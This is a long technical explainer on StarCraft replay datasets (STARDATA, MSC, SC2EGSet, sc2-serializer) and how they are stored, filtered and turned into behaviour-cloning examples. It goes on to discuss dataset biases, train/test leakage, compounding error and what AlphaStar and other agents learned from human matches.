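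Ferenczi and colleagues conclude that the older converter would have taken more than twice as long to process their collection, but their timings for the median match suggest a smaller difference. Eight copies of the older converter finish a match every 8.5 seconds, so 900,000 matches would take 89 days instead of 57. Halving the number of copies reduces the overall speed by less than half, because each copy runs faster when fewer share the processor.

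A laboratory has to re-simulate each match only once if it saves the extracted game states. sc2-serializer reads one player's view of a converted match from a fast disk in about 0.05 seconds, roughly a thousandth of the time it takes to re-simulate the match. Training usually goes through the same matches many times, so storing the converted matches is worthwhile if there is enough disk space.

### Why game states take up so much more space than commands

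The replays in STARDATA, the Brood War dataset by Lin and colleagues, take up 5.5 GB. The game states extracted from them take up 365 GB after compression, 66 times as much.

The dataset has 65,646 matches and 496 million player actions, or about 7,600 actions per match. An average replay file is 84 KB, or about 11 bytes per action, including the map and all other data in the file.

A game state, by contrast, lists every unit on the map, and Lin and colleagues saved about 30 values for each. If there are 200 units, including neutral objects such as mineral fields, and each value takes four bytes, one state takes 200 × 30 × 4 = 24,000 bytes. An average match in the dataset lasts about 23,400 frames, and they saved every third, which makes 7,800 states and 187 MB per match. Lin and colleagues report that their compression shrank the data by a factor of 38, so the uncompressed states would have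 taken nearly 14 TB, or 211 MB per match, which is close to this rough estimate.

Most of these numbers result from a few commands. If a player sends 20 Marines across the map with one command and they walk for ten seconds, STARDATA records 80 positions for each Marine, or 1,600 in total.

Parsing expands the data much less, because it adds no game states. *SC2ReSet*, the collection of original tournament replays, is 4.5 GB, and the parsed version that Białecki and colleagues released in March 2025 is 12.5 GB.

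### Saving fewer moments

The simplest way to save space is to skip most frames. How much this matters depends on what the dataset is used to study. A five-second battle in Brood War lasts 120 frames. A dataset that saves every third frame contains 40 states from it, one that saves every 24th contains five, and one that saves every 100th contains one or two. One or two states may be enough to tell who won the battle, but not to see how a player pulled damaged units back.

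A converter can also save a state whenever the player gives a command. This gives about 1,250 states instead of 15,000 for an average StarCraft II match, and each shows a situation in which the player made a decision. Ferenczi and colleagues used this method when they compared the two converters.

Robertson and Watson, who tried saving Brood War states only when a player gave a command, point out that this may miss changes early in a match, when commands are few. An enemy scout could enter the base and leave without appearing in the data. They suggest setting a minimum recording rate, and sc2-serializer has a mode that does this by saving a state at every command and at every nth step.

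### Saving only what changes

A Supply Depot that stands undamaged for ten minutes keeps the same position and health. Saving 30 values about it every second produces 18,000 numbers, nearly all of them repeats. A program can instead write the 30 values once and then save only the changes.

Robertson and Watson's database records only changes in the game state, checking for them every 24 frames. They estimate that checking every frame, or 24 times as often, would take only about eight times the space, because a building that stays the same between checks adds no data.

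Data on units that move constantly still takes up a lot of space. In a test on matches between two Protoss players, unit attributes made up 96% of the data, and 61% of the recorded changes were to workers. Workers walk between the minerals and the base throughout the match, mostly without new orders, and few studies need each one's exact position. Robertson and Watson therefore tried recording a worker less often unless it had just received a command. This cut the workers' share of the changes to 30%, which implies about 44% fewer changes overall.

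They also found that 15% of the changes came from a timer attached to each unit's orders, and another 22% from the units' direction and speed. They thought most researchers could do without these values but kept them to make the dataset as complete as possible.

Lin and colleagues also stored the differences between successive states and then compressed them with ZStandard, a general-purpose program. Their factor of 38 comes from both steps combined.

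Storing changes makes it harder to look up the game state at a single moment. Robertson and Watson's database has an index for finding the last change to each value. Without such an index, a program has to start from an earlier complete state and apply all the changes since then.

### Grouping each unit's values over time

Ferenczi and colleagues kept the repeated values but arranged them so that they would compress better. They used ZLIB, which first replaces a repeated sequence with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, then gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes. It therefore works best when the same values recur close together, which depends on the order in which the converter writes them.

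Suppose a converter saves two values, position and health, for a Barracks and a Marine at four moments. The Barracks stays at position 40 with 1,000 health. The Marine has 45 health and walks from position 12 to 15. The table shows four layouts for these numbers and the compressed size of the real unit data from 20 matches in each layout.

| Order of writing | The example | Unit data of 20 matches |
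|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment, one unit after another | 40 1000 12 45, 40 1000 13 45, … | 75.8 MB |
| Moment by moment, all positions, then all health values | 40 12 1000 45, 40 13 1000 45, … | 97.3 MB |
| All positions, moment by moment, then all health values | 40 12 40 13 40 14 40 15, 1000 45 1000 45 … | 53.6 MB |
| All positions, unit by unit, then all health values | 40 40 40 40 12 13 14 15, 1000 1000 1000 1000 45 … | 21.8 MB |

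In the last layout, each unit's values over time are stored consecutively, so the position of the Barracks becomes one long run of the same number, which ZLIB can compress to almost nothing. In the first layout, the Marine's changing position interrupts the repetition at every moment.

The second layout compresses worse than the first. Ferenczi and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. A likely reason is that the second layout scatters a building's values among those of other units, while the first keeps them together, so ZLIB can replace the whole block with one reference.

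To group values by unit, the converter has to recognise a unit from one moment to the next. This is difficult for mineral fields and geysers because the engine gives them a new identifier every time they enter or leave the player's sight. sc2-serializer matches them by position and keeps the original identifier. The engine also reports the amount of minerals left in a field as zero when the field is out of sight, so sc2-serializer repeats the last amount the player saw.

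For the same 20 matches, AlphaStar Unplugged's converter produced 383.2 MB of complete files, and sc2-serializer produced 39.5 MB. The new order saved 54 MB on the players' units, so it can explain only part of the 344 MB difference. Some of the rest may come from the maps, since sc2-serializer uses one bit per value for layers that contain only yes-or-no values. The full set of ladder matches takes up 1 TB. Ferenczi and colleagues estimate that the older format would have needed about 10 TB, which assumes that the ratio from the 20 matches holds for all the others.

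### Reading a single moment

Compression makes it inefficient to read only a small part of a match. A program has to decompress an entire match to read one moment from sc2-serializer's files, because the values for that moment are spread through the file and ZLIB's references point back to earlier data.

Unpacking takes about 0.05 seconds, the same as with the older format, because the smaller file makes up for the time needed to restore the order of the values. At that speed, a single processor core needs about 25 seconds to load a training batch of 500 moments, each from a different match. Ferenczi and colleagues found that for small models, loading short excerpts takes longer than the training step itself. For their own winner-prediction experiment, they therefore extracted the samples in advance and saved them in a simpler format. The problem disappears for a model that reads whole matches,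 or one so large that training takes longer than loading.

Ferenczi and colleagues suggest cutting each match into pieces that a program can unpack separately. With ten pieces, it would have to unpack only a tenth of the match. However, the files would grow because ZLIB couldn't refer to earlier pieces when compressing each new one. The best piece size also depends on how much of a match a study needs at a time, so they doubt that one choice would suit everyone.

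Each file stores the score and the economy first, then the overview maps, and finally the units, which take up the most space. This order helps a little, because a program that uses only the economic data can stop reading before it reaches the maps.

### Brood War datasets

For *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2012) re-simulated 7,649 matches between professionals and other strong players. They saved each player's economy every 25 frames and the positions of mobile units every 100 frames, along with the units' orders and a log of battles.

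To save space, Synnaeve and Bessière also divided each map into about 20 regions and stored the walking distances between those instead of between individual squares. A map of 128 × 128 squares has 134 million pairs of squares, far too many to store a distance for each, while 20 regions have only 190 pairs. StarCraft AI lists the resulting dataset at 2.1 GB, compared with 644 MB for the original replays.

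Robertson and Watson's more detailed dataset, made from the same collection, takes up 19.6 GB. In 3,751 of 7,660 replays, they found commands that referred to units that did not exist in the re-simulated match, a sign of faulty playback. They removed every match in which more than 1% of the units were invalid, leaving 4,577.

Synnaeve and Bessière described their replays as uncorrupted, but they re-simulated the same files, so about 3,000 of their matches probably contain states that never occurred in the original match. Anyone who uses their dataset should first remove the matches that Robertson and Watson rejected.

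*RedDwarfData* (Merelo-Guervós, Fernández-Ares and colleagues, 2017) reduces Robertson and Watson's database to a table that can be read in any programming language. It covers 4,655 matches, slightly more than calculated above. The table has a new row whenever either player's minerals, gas or supply changes, and repeats the last known values for everything else. It gives the value of each player's units as the resources they cost, with no information about individual units. The value of the enemy's units is an estimate based on what the player has seen. The dataset is meant for teaching and for experiments such as predicting the winner, where a complete database would be unnecessarily difficult to use.

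STARDATA is the largest of these collections and records movement in the most detail. Its main gap is that most of its matches have no label for the winner. *MSC* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2017) points this out and notes the same problem in Synnaeve and Bessière's dataset. STARDATA includes the original replays, so a researcher can recover some results by checking which player left first.

Both STARDATA and Synnaeve and Bessière's dataset list the battles in each match, which helps researchers find the few minutes relevant to combat. Synnaeve and Bessière's program starts recording an attack when a unit dies with at least two military units nearby. It found an average of 11 to 36 attacks per match, depending on the matchup. For STARDATA, Lin and colleagues group deaths that occur close together in time and space, discard groups of fewer than three, and add six seconds before and after each battle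 to include the armies' manoeuvres. Both methods miss confrontations in which one army retreats before any unit dies.

### StarCraft II datasets

Wu and colleagues built MSC for research on macromanagement. It contains 36,619 ladder matches, which they sampled every eight game steps and then thinned out, usually to between 100 and 300 moments per match. For each moment, the dataset gives the player's economy, units and research, the enemy units in sight, and a set of small maps. It pairs these with the next thing the player chose to build, train or research. MSC leaves out orders to move and attack, so a program cannot learn from it how to control units in a fight.

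StarCraftImage, by Kulinski and colleagues, turns 60,000 ladder matches into 3.6 million small images. They wanted a dataset as easy to use as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that many people use for their first image-recognition program. Each image divides the map into a 64 × 64 grid and covers 255 game steps, or about 11 seconds. For each type of unit, every square stores the last step at which a unit of that type was there. A Marine that walks across three squares might leave the numbers 100, 150 and 200, so the image shows which way it went.

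The dataset is only 10.6 GB, about 3 KB per image. But if a second Marine of the same player later crosses the same squares, its numbers overwrite those of the first. Kulinski and colleagues accept this because such overlaps are rare and they designed the images for spatial tasks, such as identifying unit types from their positions. Following a battle from second to second requires a different dataset.

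SC2EGSet contains parsed tournament matches. In *Datasheet*, Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) report that the first version covers 55 tournaments played between 2016 and 2022. The dataset grew from 12.5 GB in March 2025 to 22.1 GB in December 2025, but a single 9.5 GB file accounts for nearly all of the increase, so the larger download is not evidence of additional matches. Białecki and colleagues give no match count for the December release, but its roughly 70 archives of match data suggest that the collection has grown since the first version.

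Ferenczi and colleagues converted tournament matches with sc2-serializer and published them in a repository at Monash University in Australia, where Newbury and Ferenczi (2024) had earlier uploaded converted files. The converted files contain far more of the game state than SC2EGSet does, but only sc2-serializer's own software can read them.

| Dataset | Game | Matches | How often it records the match | Contents | Unsuitable for |
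|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synnaeve and Bessière | Brood War | 7,649, many with faulty playback | economy every 25 frames, positions every 100 | partial state | micromanagement; questions about who won |
| Robertson and Watson | Brood War | about 4,600 | changes every 24 frames | nearly full state | the fastest micromanagement |
| STARDATA, by Lin and colleagues | Brood War | 65,646 | every 3 frames | full state | questions about who won, unless the researcher recovers the results |
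| RedDwarfData, by Merelo-Guervós and colleagues | Brood War | 4,655 | when resources or supply change | summary | anything involving positions or individual units |
| MSC, by Wu and colleagues | StarCraft II | 36,619 | every 8 steps, then thinned out | summary of one player's view | combat and unit control |
| StarCraftImage, by Kulinski and colleagues | StarCraft II | 60,000 | one image per 255 steps | summary of positions | the course of a battle; players' commands |
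| SC2EGSet, by Białecki and colleagues | StarCraft II | 17,895 in the 2023 version | economy about every 7 seconds, commands and events as they occur | commands and summaries | exact positions; what a player could see |
| Monash set, by Ferenczi and colleagues | StarCraft II | not stated | at each player command | nearly full observations | quick access to single moments; typical ladder play |

Researchers who need data that a dataset leaves out can often extract it from the original replays. The replays for STARDATA and SC2EGSet are available, and Robertson and Watson published their extraction program so others could run it with a shorter interval. Re-simulating the 17,895 tournament matches behind SC2EGSet would take a 16-core machine a little over a day if each took as long to process as a median match, or four to five days if they took as long per match as the sample of 20. Getting the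 right maps and game versions could easily take longer.

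## Choosing matches and turning them into training examples

A re-simulated match is a long series of game states with commands at irregular intervals. Behaviour cloning needs pairs, each containing what one player could observe and the action that player then took. Researchers have to choose which matches to use and convert each one into these pairs.

### Which matches to keep

For AlphaStar Unplugged, Mathieu and colleagues started from about 20 million public matches, of which nearly 5 million came from the game versions they had chosen. They kept only matches between players with an MMR above 3,500, on a scale from roughly 0 to 7,000, which left about 1.4 million. The version filter removed about 15 million of the 18.6 million discarded matches. The MMR threshold admits the top 22% of players, who account for about 28% of the matches, presumably because stronger players play more often.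 Each match supplies two episodes, one from each player's side, so the dataset has 2.8 million episodes.

Other projects have set different thresholds. *TacticCraft* (2025), which adapts a StarCraft II program's tactics to instructions in ordinary language, raised the threshold to 4,800. Michał Opanowicz, in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, lowered it to 2,500 but used only one map, to keep the project small enough for a single home computer.

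| Project | Matches | Players' rating | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | 1.4 million | above 3,500 | versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 |
| AlphaStar, by Vinyals and colleagues | 971,000 | above 3,500 | versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 |
| *TStarBot-X* | 309,571 | at least one above 3,500 | Zerg against Zerg |
| *TacticCraft* | from about 50,000 | 4,800 or more | Zerg against Zerg |
| MSC, by Wu and colleagues | 36,619 | both above 1,000 | over 10,000 game steps; both players above 10 APM |
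| Opanowicz | about 18,000 | at least one above 2,500 | at least one Protoss player; one map; over one minute |

Some of these conditions also remove valid matches. Wu and colleagues used three filters to exclude broken files and inactive players, which removed 43% of their 64,396 replays. But one filter excluded matches shorter than 10,000 game steps, or nearly seven and a half minutes, so it also removed every match that an early attack decided before then. A program trained on the remaining matches has examples of players who neglected their early defences and survived, but not of those who quickly lost.

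### Converting one match

Suppose a Terran player beats a Zerg player in 11 minutes. At 22.4 game steps per second, the match has 11 × 60 × 22.4 = 14,784 steps, close to the average of 15,000.

The converter first makes two episodes from the match recording, one for each player. The Terran episode ends with a result of +1 and the Zerg episode with −1. Each episode also includes the player's rating and the game version, so a model can take them into account.

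Next, the converter restricts each episode to what its player could see. If the Zerg player starts a Spire, the building doesn't appear in the Terran player's list of units until a Terran scout finds it. In the format that Mathieu and colleagues use, this list has up to 512 entries with 43 numbers each. The observation also includes eight map layers of 128 × 128 points, such as terrain and visibility, and totals such as minerals and supply.

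The restriction only approximates a person's view. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar little more than the owner and position of enemy units outside the camera, but its list of units also included facts a person has to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy. The converter in PySC2 can also add the opponent's economy, unit counts and upgrades. This information should go only to the value function, as it did in AlphaStar's training, because the policy won't have it in a match.

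Finally, the converter drops the steps on which the player gave no command. For each remaining step, it records the delay, the number of game steps until the next command. Here is an invented excerpt from the Terran episode:

| Game step | Command | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | train a Marine | 9 |
| 8,009 | move the camera to the army | 4 |
| 8,013 | send twelve Marines to a point | 37 |
| 8,050 | build a Supply Depot | set by the next command |

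The 50 steps from 8,000 to 8,049 become three examples. Each action includes a delay, the waiting time that the model has to predict. PySC2 allows delays of 1 to 127 steps, or up to 5.7 seconds. A converter has to split a longer pause or record it as shorter than it was.

This shortens the average match from 15,000 steps to about 1,250 observations per side, a twelfth as many. The published totals give the same averages, with 3.5 billion observations across 2.8 million episodes and 21 billion game steps across 1.4 million matches. The step total is only six times the observation total because it counts each match once, while the observation total counts both sides.

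### Why the empty steps are a problem

If the converter kept every step, a policy that never did anything would predict the player's actions correctly about 92% of the time but lose every match. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a similar problem in Minecraft, a game about building and survival. People pressed no key and didn't move the mouse in 35% of their recorded actions, but the model trained to imitate them was often idle more than 95% of the time. Removing these empty actions from the training data helped. In later tests, removing only runs of three or more worked slightly better than removing all of them, so short pauses apparently contain useful information. The StarCraft format keeps the length of each pause as a number.

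It doesn't keep what the player saw during the pause. Also saving a state roughly every second would fill this gap, but according to the sc2-serializer documentation, this increases the size of the tournament data from 55.5 GB to about 83 GB.

The delay is also difficult to predict because it can depend on events that happen after the program has to choose it, and more data can't fix this. In the excerpt, the Terran player waited 37 steps after sending out the Marines. The player may have planned to wait longer, but Zerglings appeared after 27 steps. The program has to choose its delay at step 8,013, before the Zerglings appear. A model can at best learn how long players usually wait in such situations.

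### When the observation and the command don't match

The converter pairs each command with the observation from the moment the command took effect, but the player decided earlier. A person needs at least about a fifth of a second, or four or five game steps, to see something and click, and considerably longer to weigh a decision. Suppose Zerglings come into view at step 8,040 and the player orders a retreat at step 8,050. The training example shows the Zerglings where they were at step 8,050, already close to the Marines, so the model may learn to retreat when the enemy is close instead of when it first appears. In a live match the program also needs time to compute its response, so it would retreat later than the player did.

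Pairing each command with an observation from a few steps earlier would correct this example but spoil others, because some commands aren't reactions and a replay doesn't show which ones are. A player who trains a worker every 12 seconds by habit, for instance, isn't reacting to any event.

The recording also doesn't show what the player noticed. The camera position narrows this down, but a player watching a battle may overlook a warning on the overview map. If enemy aircraft are killing the player's workers at the time, the training example pairs an observation that includes the aircraft with a command that doesn't respond to them. The model then learns that a good player ignores the attack.

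### Translating clicks into actions

Players' mouse and keyboard inputs don't correspond one to one with a program's actions. To move a unit, a player may press M, hold Shift to queue the order, and click on a destination. In the 2017 interface, Vinyals and colleagues combined these three inputs into one action. The raw interface also combines selecting units with giving the order. This is one reason why 1,250 observations in 11 minutes, or about 114 a minute, is well below the actions per minute that the game displays for strong players.

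Merging selection and command into a single action makes the examples cleaner but gives the program an ability people lack. An earlier version of the program in *TStarBot-X* had to select units in one step and command them in a later one, as a person does. After imitation training, the game counted only about half of that version's actions as effective. With the merged action, the share was 80% to 85%.

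The same command can also mean different things. A right-click appears in the replay as "Smart", and its effect depends on the selected unit and the target. It sets the point where new units gather if a Hatchery (the main Zerg building) is selected, but orders an attack if soldiers are selected and the target is an enemy. *TStarBot-X* therefore replaced such commands with specific ones before training.

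Camera movements need similar treatment. A player scrolls by holding the mouse at the edge of the screen, but a program using PySC2 must give exact coordinates for each new position. One scroll across the map becomes a long chain of camera actions that a network can hardly reproduce. Opanowicz kept only the last position in each chain.

Some commands in the recordings are not in the program's list of actions. For *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, Niels Justesen and Sebastian Risi trained a network to choose among the 58 things a Protoss player can produce in Brood War. They had to exclude six matches in which the Protoss player used a rare spell to take over a Terran worker and could then produce Terran units and buildings.

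### Repeated clicks and rare decisions

Redundant clicks also end up in the training data. The human Zerg players in AlphaStar's evaluation averaged 317 actions a minute, but only about 205 effective ones. If a player clicks four times on the same spot, the last three clicks only repeat the first decision. A model that repeats the previous command gets those three right, so its accuracy rises without any improvement in its play. This may explain why Mathieu and colleagues' network receives most parts of the previous action as input, but not its target point on the map. They left that out because including it caused too much overfitting, meaning that the network learned patterns in the training data that didn't help on new data.

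Important decisions are rare. A player may order hundreds of movements in a match but research a particular upgrade only once. If every example counts equally, a model can predict the upgrade badly and still have a low average error. To correct for this, *TStarBot-X* weighted the examples by action type. It gave pauses a weight of 0.2 and "Smart" commands 0.25. If an action type occurred less than once per match on average, its weight was the number of matches divided by the number of times it occurred, up to a maximum of 10. With 309,571 matches, an action that occurred 50,000 times would get a weight of 6.2, and one that occurred 10,000 times would get 10 because the limit applies before it reaches 31.

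Using the same matches, these weights raised the imitation policy's win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 68% to 85%. The weighted data no longer reflects how often people make each decision, but for a program meant to win, learning the rare decisions matters more than copying human habits exactly.

### The missing intention

Two players in nearly the same position may act differently because they have different plans. Justesen and Risi point out that identical situations in their data therefore have different labels, and that players also make mistakes. This limits how accurate any model can be. If 60% of players in a given position expand and 40% attack, a model that always predicts expansion there is right 60% of the time, and no model given the same observation can do better.

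Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar a substitute for the player's plan. From each replay they extracted the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed and a summary of all the units, buildings and upgrades the player had during the match. The policy received this information as an extra input from the start of the episode, so it could learn that players with one build order attack at a given point while those with another expand, instead of mixing the two. In 10% of cases the researchers left this input blank so that the policy also learned to play without it, as it later did on the ladder.

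However, the summary records what happened, which is only partly what the player planned. If the Terran player in the example scouts the Spire at seven minutes and responds with anti-aircraft units, the summary includes those units from the first second of the episode. The model can therefore predict them without using the information about the Spire, and it may fail to build them when it plays without a summary.

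### What the sample contains too much or too little of

The counts that Lin and colleagues give for STARDATA show how unevenly recorded matches cover Brood War.

| Matchup | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss–Zerg | 18,016 | 27.4% |
| Protoss–Terran | 17,385 | 26.5% |
| Terran–Zerg | 14,531 | 22.1% |
| Protoss–Protoss | 7,015 | 10.7% |
| Zerg–Zerg | 6,149 | 9.4% |
| Terran–Terran | 2,550 | 3.9% |

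The dataset has seven Protoss–Zerg matches for every Terran–Terran match. Some of this gap would exist even if everyone picked a race at random, since each mixed matchup would then make up 22% of matches and each same-race matchup 11%. Terran is also the least common race, with 28% of player slots. But even at that share, random pairing would produce about 5,200 Terran–Terran matches, twice the actual number. Players chose which recordings to upload, and they may have preferred other matchups.

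An overall score can hide poor results in a rare matchup. If a model predicts the winner correctly in 90% of other matches but only 50% of Terran–Terran ones, which is no better than guessing, its overall accuracy is still 88%. Lin and colleagues also note that Terran–Terran matches usually last very long and Zerg–Zerg matches tend to end early. Sampling moments instead of whole matches therefore overrepresents Terran–Terran play and underrepresents Zerg–Zerg play relative to their shares of matches in the table.

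Matches are distributed even more unevenly across maps. STARDATA has 524 maps, but Fighting Spirit accounts for 19,817 matches, or 30%, while 342 maps appear ten times or fewer. Mathieu and colleagues' StarCraft II matches cover only ten maps. Blizzard regularly replaces the ladder's maps, and did so a few weeks before AlphaStar's ladder matches. The researchers didn't retrain the program, so they had it play only on the four of the seven current maps that it had been trained on.

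A researcher who wants only the best players must discard nearly all the data. Of Mathieu and colleagues' 2,776,466 episodes, only 64,894, or 2.3%, come from matches between players rated above 6,000, about the level of the finished AlphaStar.

The matchmaking system adds a subtler distortion because it pairs players of similar skill. An amateur rated 3,600 who beats another player at that level receives +1, and a professional who loses to another professional receives −1, even though that professional would consistently beat the amateur. Mathieu and colleagues explain that the result of a match is therefore a weak measure of how good the decisions in it were.

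Balance patches change which strategies work, so a build order that was strong in one version of the game may be overrepresented in data meant for a later version. Mathieu and colleagues include the version number with every episode, so a model can tell the versions apart, but the number doesn't make up for a patch that is missing from the data.

Finally, losers usually resign, so the recordings contain few examples of a winner searching the map for the last enemy building. A model has to do this to beat a bot that never resigns. Using supply, the game's measure of how many units a player has, Lin and colleagues compared each loser's final size with its largest size during the match. The ratios form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with an additional peak at 1 for players who gave up while their forces were at their largest, which is highest for Zerg players. A value function therefore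 has to predict a loss for some players with large armies, although the final observation may not show why they left.

### Separating training data from test data

Researchers test a model on examples it has not trained on. But if they shuffle all observations and set aside a random tenth for testing, the training and test sets contain nearly the same moments, because successive observations from a StarCraft II episode are about half a second apart. The chance that at least one of a test observation's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.1², or 99%.

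Putting observations from one match in both the training and test sets does the most harm when the model predicts the winner, because all of those observations have the same answer. A network can learn to recognise the match, for example from the exact positions of its buildings, and memorise who won. It would then score well on the test observations from that match but might do no better than guessing on a new one.

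Justesen and Risi avoided most of this. Their 2,005 matches gave 789,571 examples, about 394 per match. They put the first 80% of the examples in the training set and the rest in the test set, and shuffled the training examples only afterwards. Because the examples from each match were still together when the sets were divided, at most one match could be split between them.

When each match yields two episodes, both have to go into the same set, as do duplicate files of one match from different websites. If 90% of episodes go into the training set at random, about 90% of the test episodes have their counterpart there, showing the same battles from the other side and with the opposite result.

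Lin and colleagues divided STARDATA randomly by match, with 59,060 for training, 3,289 for development (comparing versions of a model while it is being built) and 3,297 for the final test. Because the division is random, the map Fighting Spirit probably makes up about 30% of the test set too, and the score mainly reflects performance on familiar maps. Some maps in the test set may not appear in training, which Lin and colleagues accept because a good model should be able to judge a new map from similar ones. A researcher could measure that ability separately by reserving every match on certain maps for the test. STARDATA has 83 maps with more than 100 matches each, enough to set several aside. Testing how well a model copes with balance changes would require training matches from before a patch and test matches from after it.

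## What models have learned from replays, and where that stops

Testing a network on held-out matches measures how well it predicts players' commands, but not how well it plays, because in a live match its own commands affect the situations it faces. Networks trained only on replays have become competent StarCraft players, but AlphaStar had to play new matches to reach the level of the best players in its training data.

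### The behaviour-cloning loss

Mathieu and colleagues train their imitation policy by minimising the loss

L = − Σ log μ̂(a_t | s_t).

Here s_t is the observation at decision t of an episode, and a_t is the command the player then gave. The recorded players' unknown policy is μ, and μ̂ is the network's estimate of it, so μ̂(a_t | s_t) is the probability the network gave to the player's actual command. The sum runs over all decisions in the episode. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign turns the total into a penalty. A command that the network predicted with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

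The network's average loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often players make each choice. If 60% of players expand in some position and 40% attack, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 60% and 40%. A network that always predicts expansion with near certainty incurs a large penalty in the 40% of cases where players attack.

Each action has several parts, such as its type, delay, units and target. Their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per part. If the network gives the correct type a probability of 0.5, the correct delay 0.1, the correct units 0.4 and the correct target 0.05, the whole action has a probability of 0.001. Its loss is 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.92 + 3.00 = 6.91. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way.

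This formula doesn't include winning, and a network with a lower loss can play worse. Mathieu and colleagues trained one network with an LSTM memory and one without memory. The LSTM network reached a lower loss but won only 70% of its matches against the built-in Elite opponent, while the network without memory won 84%. They found this surprising and didn't explain it. One possible explanation is that memory lets a network recognise a player's habits from earlier commands. That helps it predict the player's next command, but in a live match the earlier commands are the network's own. A transformer, another type of network with memory, won 85%, and 89% after twice as much training.

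### How a copied policy gets lost

Mathieu and colleagues define coverage as the share of possible combinations of situation and action that appear in the data. In StarCraft II it is extremely low. Their dataset contains 3.5 billion observations, each with one action. Even if all of them came from the same situation, they would cover less than one in 10^16 of the roughly 10^26 actions possible there. A network can still do well by treating similar situations alike, but the data doesn't determine how far the similarity extends.

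Predictions get harder during a match because every command affects the situation the policy faces next. Suppose a policy fails to build a Supply Depot at the usual time. Its production stops, and it soon has 1,000 unspent minerals. Strong players rarely get into this position, so the recordings have few examples of recovering from it. The policy may keep ordering soldiers it can't produce, because players usually order soldiers at that point in a match.

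Researchers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible damage grows with the square of the length of the task. For a simple calculation, assume that each decision carries a 0.1% risk of a mistake that leads into unfamiliar situations, and that the policy never finds its way back. An average match has 1,250 decisions, so the chance of avoiding such a mistake throughout is

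0.999^1,250 ≈ 29%.

On average, the policy makes 537 of the 1,250 decisions in situations that appear in no recorded match. A test on recorded matches would show only 1.25 mistakes per match, because after each wrong prediction the test continues from the situation the player reached.

The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower risk, such as 0.01% per decision. The policy then spends about 75 decisions of an average match in unfamiliar situations, and 288, nearly four times as many, in a match twice as long. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst case of T²ε mistakes in T steps for a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps this bound at T, since a policy can't make more mistakes than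 there are steps.

If a policy returns to familiar situations after ten decisions, a 0.1% risk leads to about 12 unfamiliar decisions per match instead of 537. To learn to recover this way, it needs recordings of people who made similar mistakes and kept playing. Weaker players supply many of these, which is one argument for keeping their matches in the dataset.

Ross and colleagues propose another remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). The policy plays, an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the researcher adds these answers to the data and trains the policy again. After several rounds, the data includes the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce. Existing replays don't contain these answers, so for StarCraft a strong player would have to go through the program's matches and supply about 1,250 commands for each. However, *Toward the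 Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, access to an expert gives no advantage over plain behaviour cloning, because the expert can't help after a mistake that nobody can undo.

### Predicting what a player builds next

In *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, Justesen and Risi avoided much of this difficulty by copying only one kind of decision. Their network chose what a Protoss player in Brood War should produce next, and an existing bot, UAlbertaBot, did everything else. The network's input was 210 numbers representing the player's units, buildings and research, everything in production and its progress, the enemy units seen so far, and the supply.

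The network learned from 789,571 examples and named the next product correctly 45.4% of the time. The correct product was among its top three guesses 77% of the time. Always guessing a worker, the most common product, is right 26.1% of the time. Without information about the enemy, the accuracy of the network's first guess fell to 41.8%, so what players build depends mostly on their own economy and army, and only a little on what they have seen of the opponent.

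The researchers then had the bot play 100 matches with each of several settings against the Terran opponent built into the game.

| How the bot chose what to produce | Matches won |
|---|---|
| At random | 0% |
| Always the network's most likely option | 53% |
| Drawn according to the network's probabilities, without enemy information | 59% |
| Drawn according to the network's probabilities | 68% |
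| A fixed early attack written by hand | 100% |

Always choosing the most likely option gives the best predictions, but the bot plays worse that way than when it chooses at random according to the predicted probabilities. No upgrade was ever the most likely option, so the bot never researched one. It also built about 33 Dragoons (soldiers that shoot from a distance) and only one or two Zealots per match, although people prefer a mixture. When it chose according to the probabilities, it built about 17 Dragoons and 15 Zealots. It won 68% of its matches when it could see the enemy and 59% when it could not, a difference small enough to be chance with 100 matches each.

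The hand-written attack won every match, so the network's strategy was far from the best available, partly because the bot couldn't carry out what the network had learned. When skilled players are ahead, they often take another base and win later with a larger army. The network copied this, but UAlbertaBot made odd mistakes when it had to control several bases and groups of units, so an early win was safer. The network had also learned from players who could use every Protoss unit, while Justesen and Risi had to block six unit types that the bot handled badly. They suspect that this caused some of the network's strange decisions late in the game, when it sometimes ordered around 20 Pylons (the Protoss supply building) in a row.

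### What human matches gave AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues applied behaviour cloning to the whole game and used 971,000 replays to train a separate network for each race. They then fine-tuned the networks with a second, shorter phase of training on about 16,000 matches won by players with an MMR above 6,200. On the ladder, the resulting policies reached an MMR of 3,947 with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg.

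Their average is higher than the rating of 84% of players, which is impressive for a program that had never learned from its own matches. But every player in its training data was rated above 3,500. The Zerg policy therefore played about as well as the weakest players in that data, and about 2,650 points below the players whose wins it was trained on last. Compounding error probably explains part of the gap. The policy also mixed the habits of many players, and on the ladder it reacted with a delay that was absent from its training data.

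Reinforcement learning then improved these policies in new matches. The researchers compared several versions in their smaller setup, with one map and only Protoss players, to find out which uses of human data mattered.

| Use of human matches | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning alone | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
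| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
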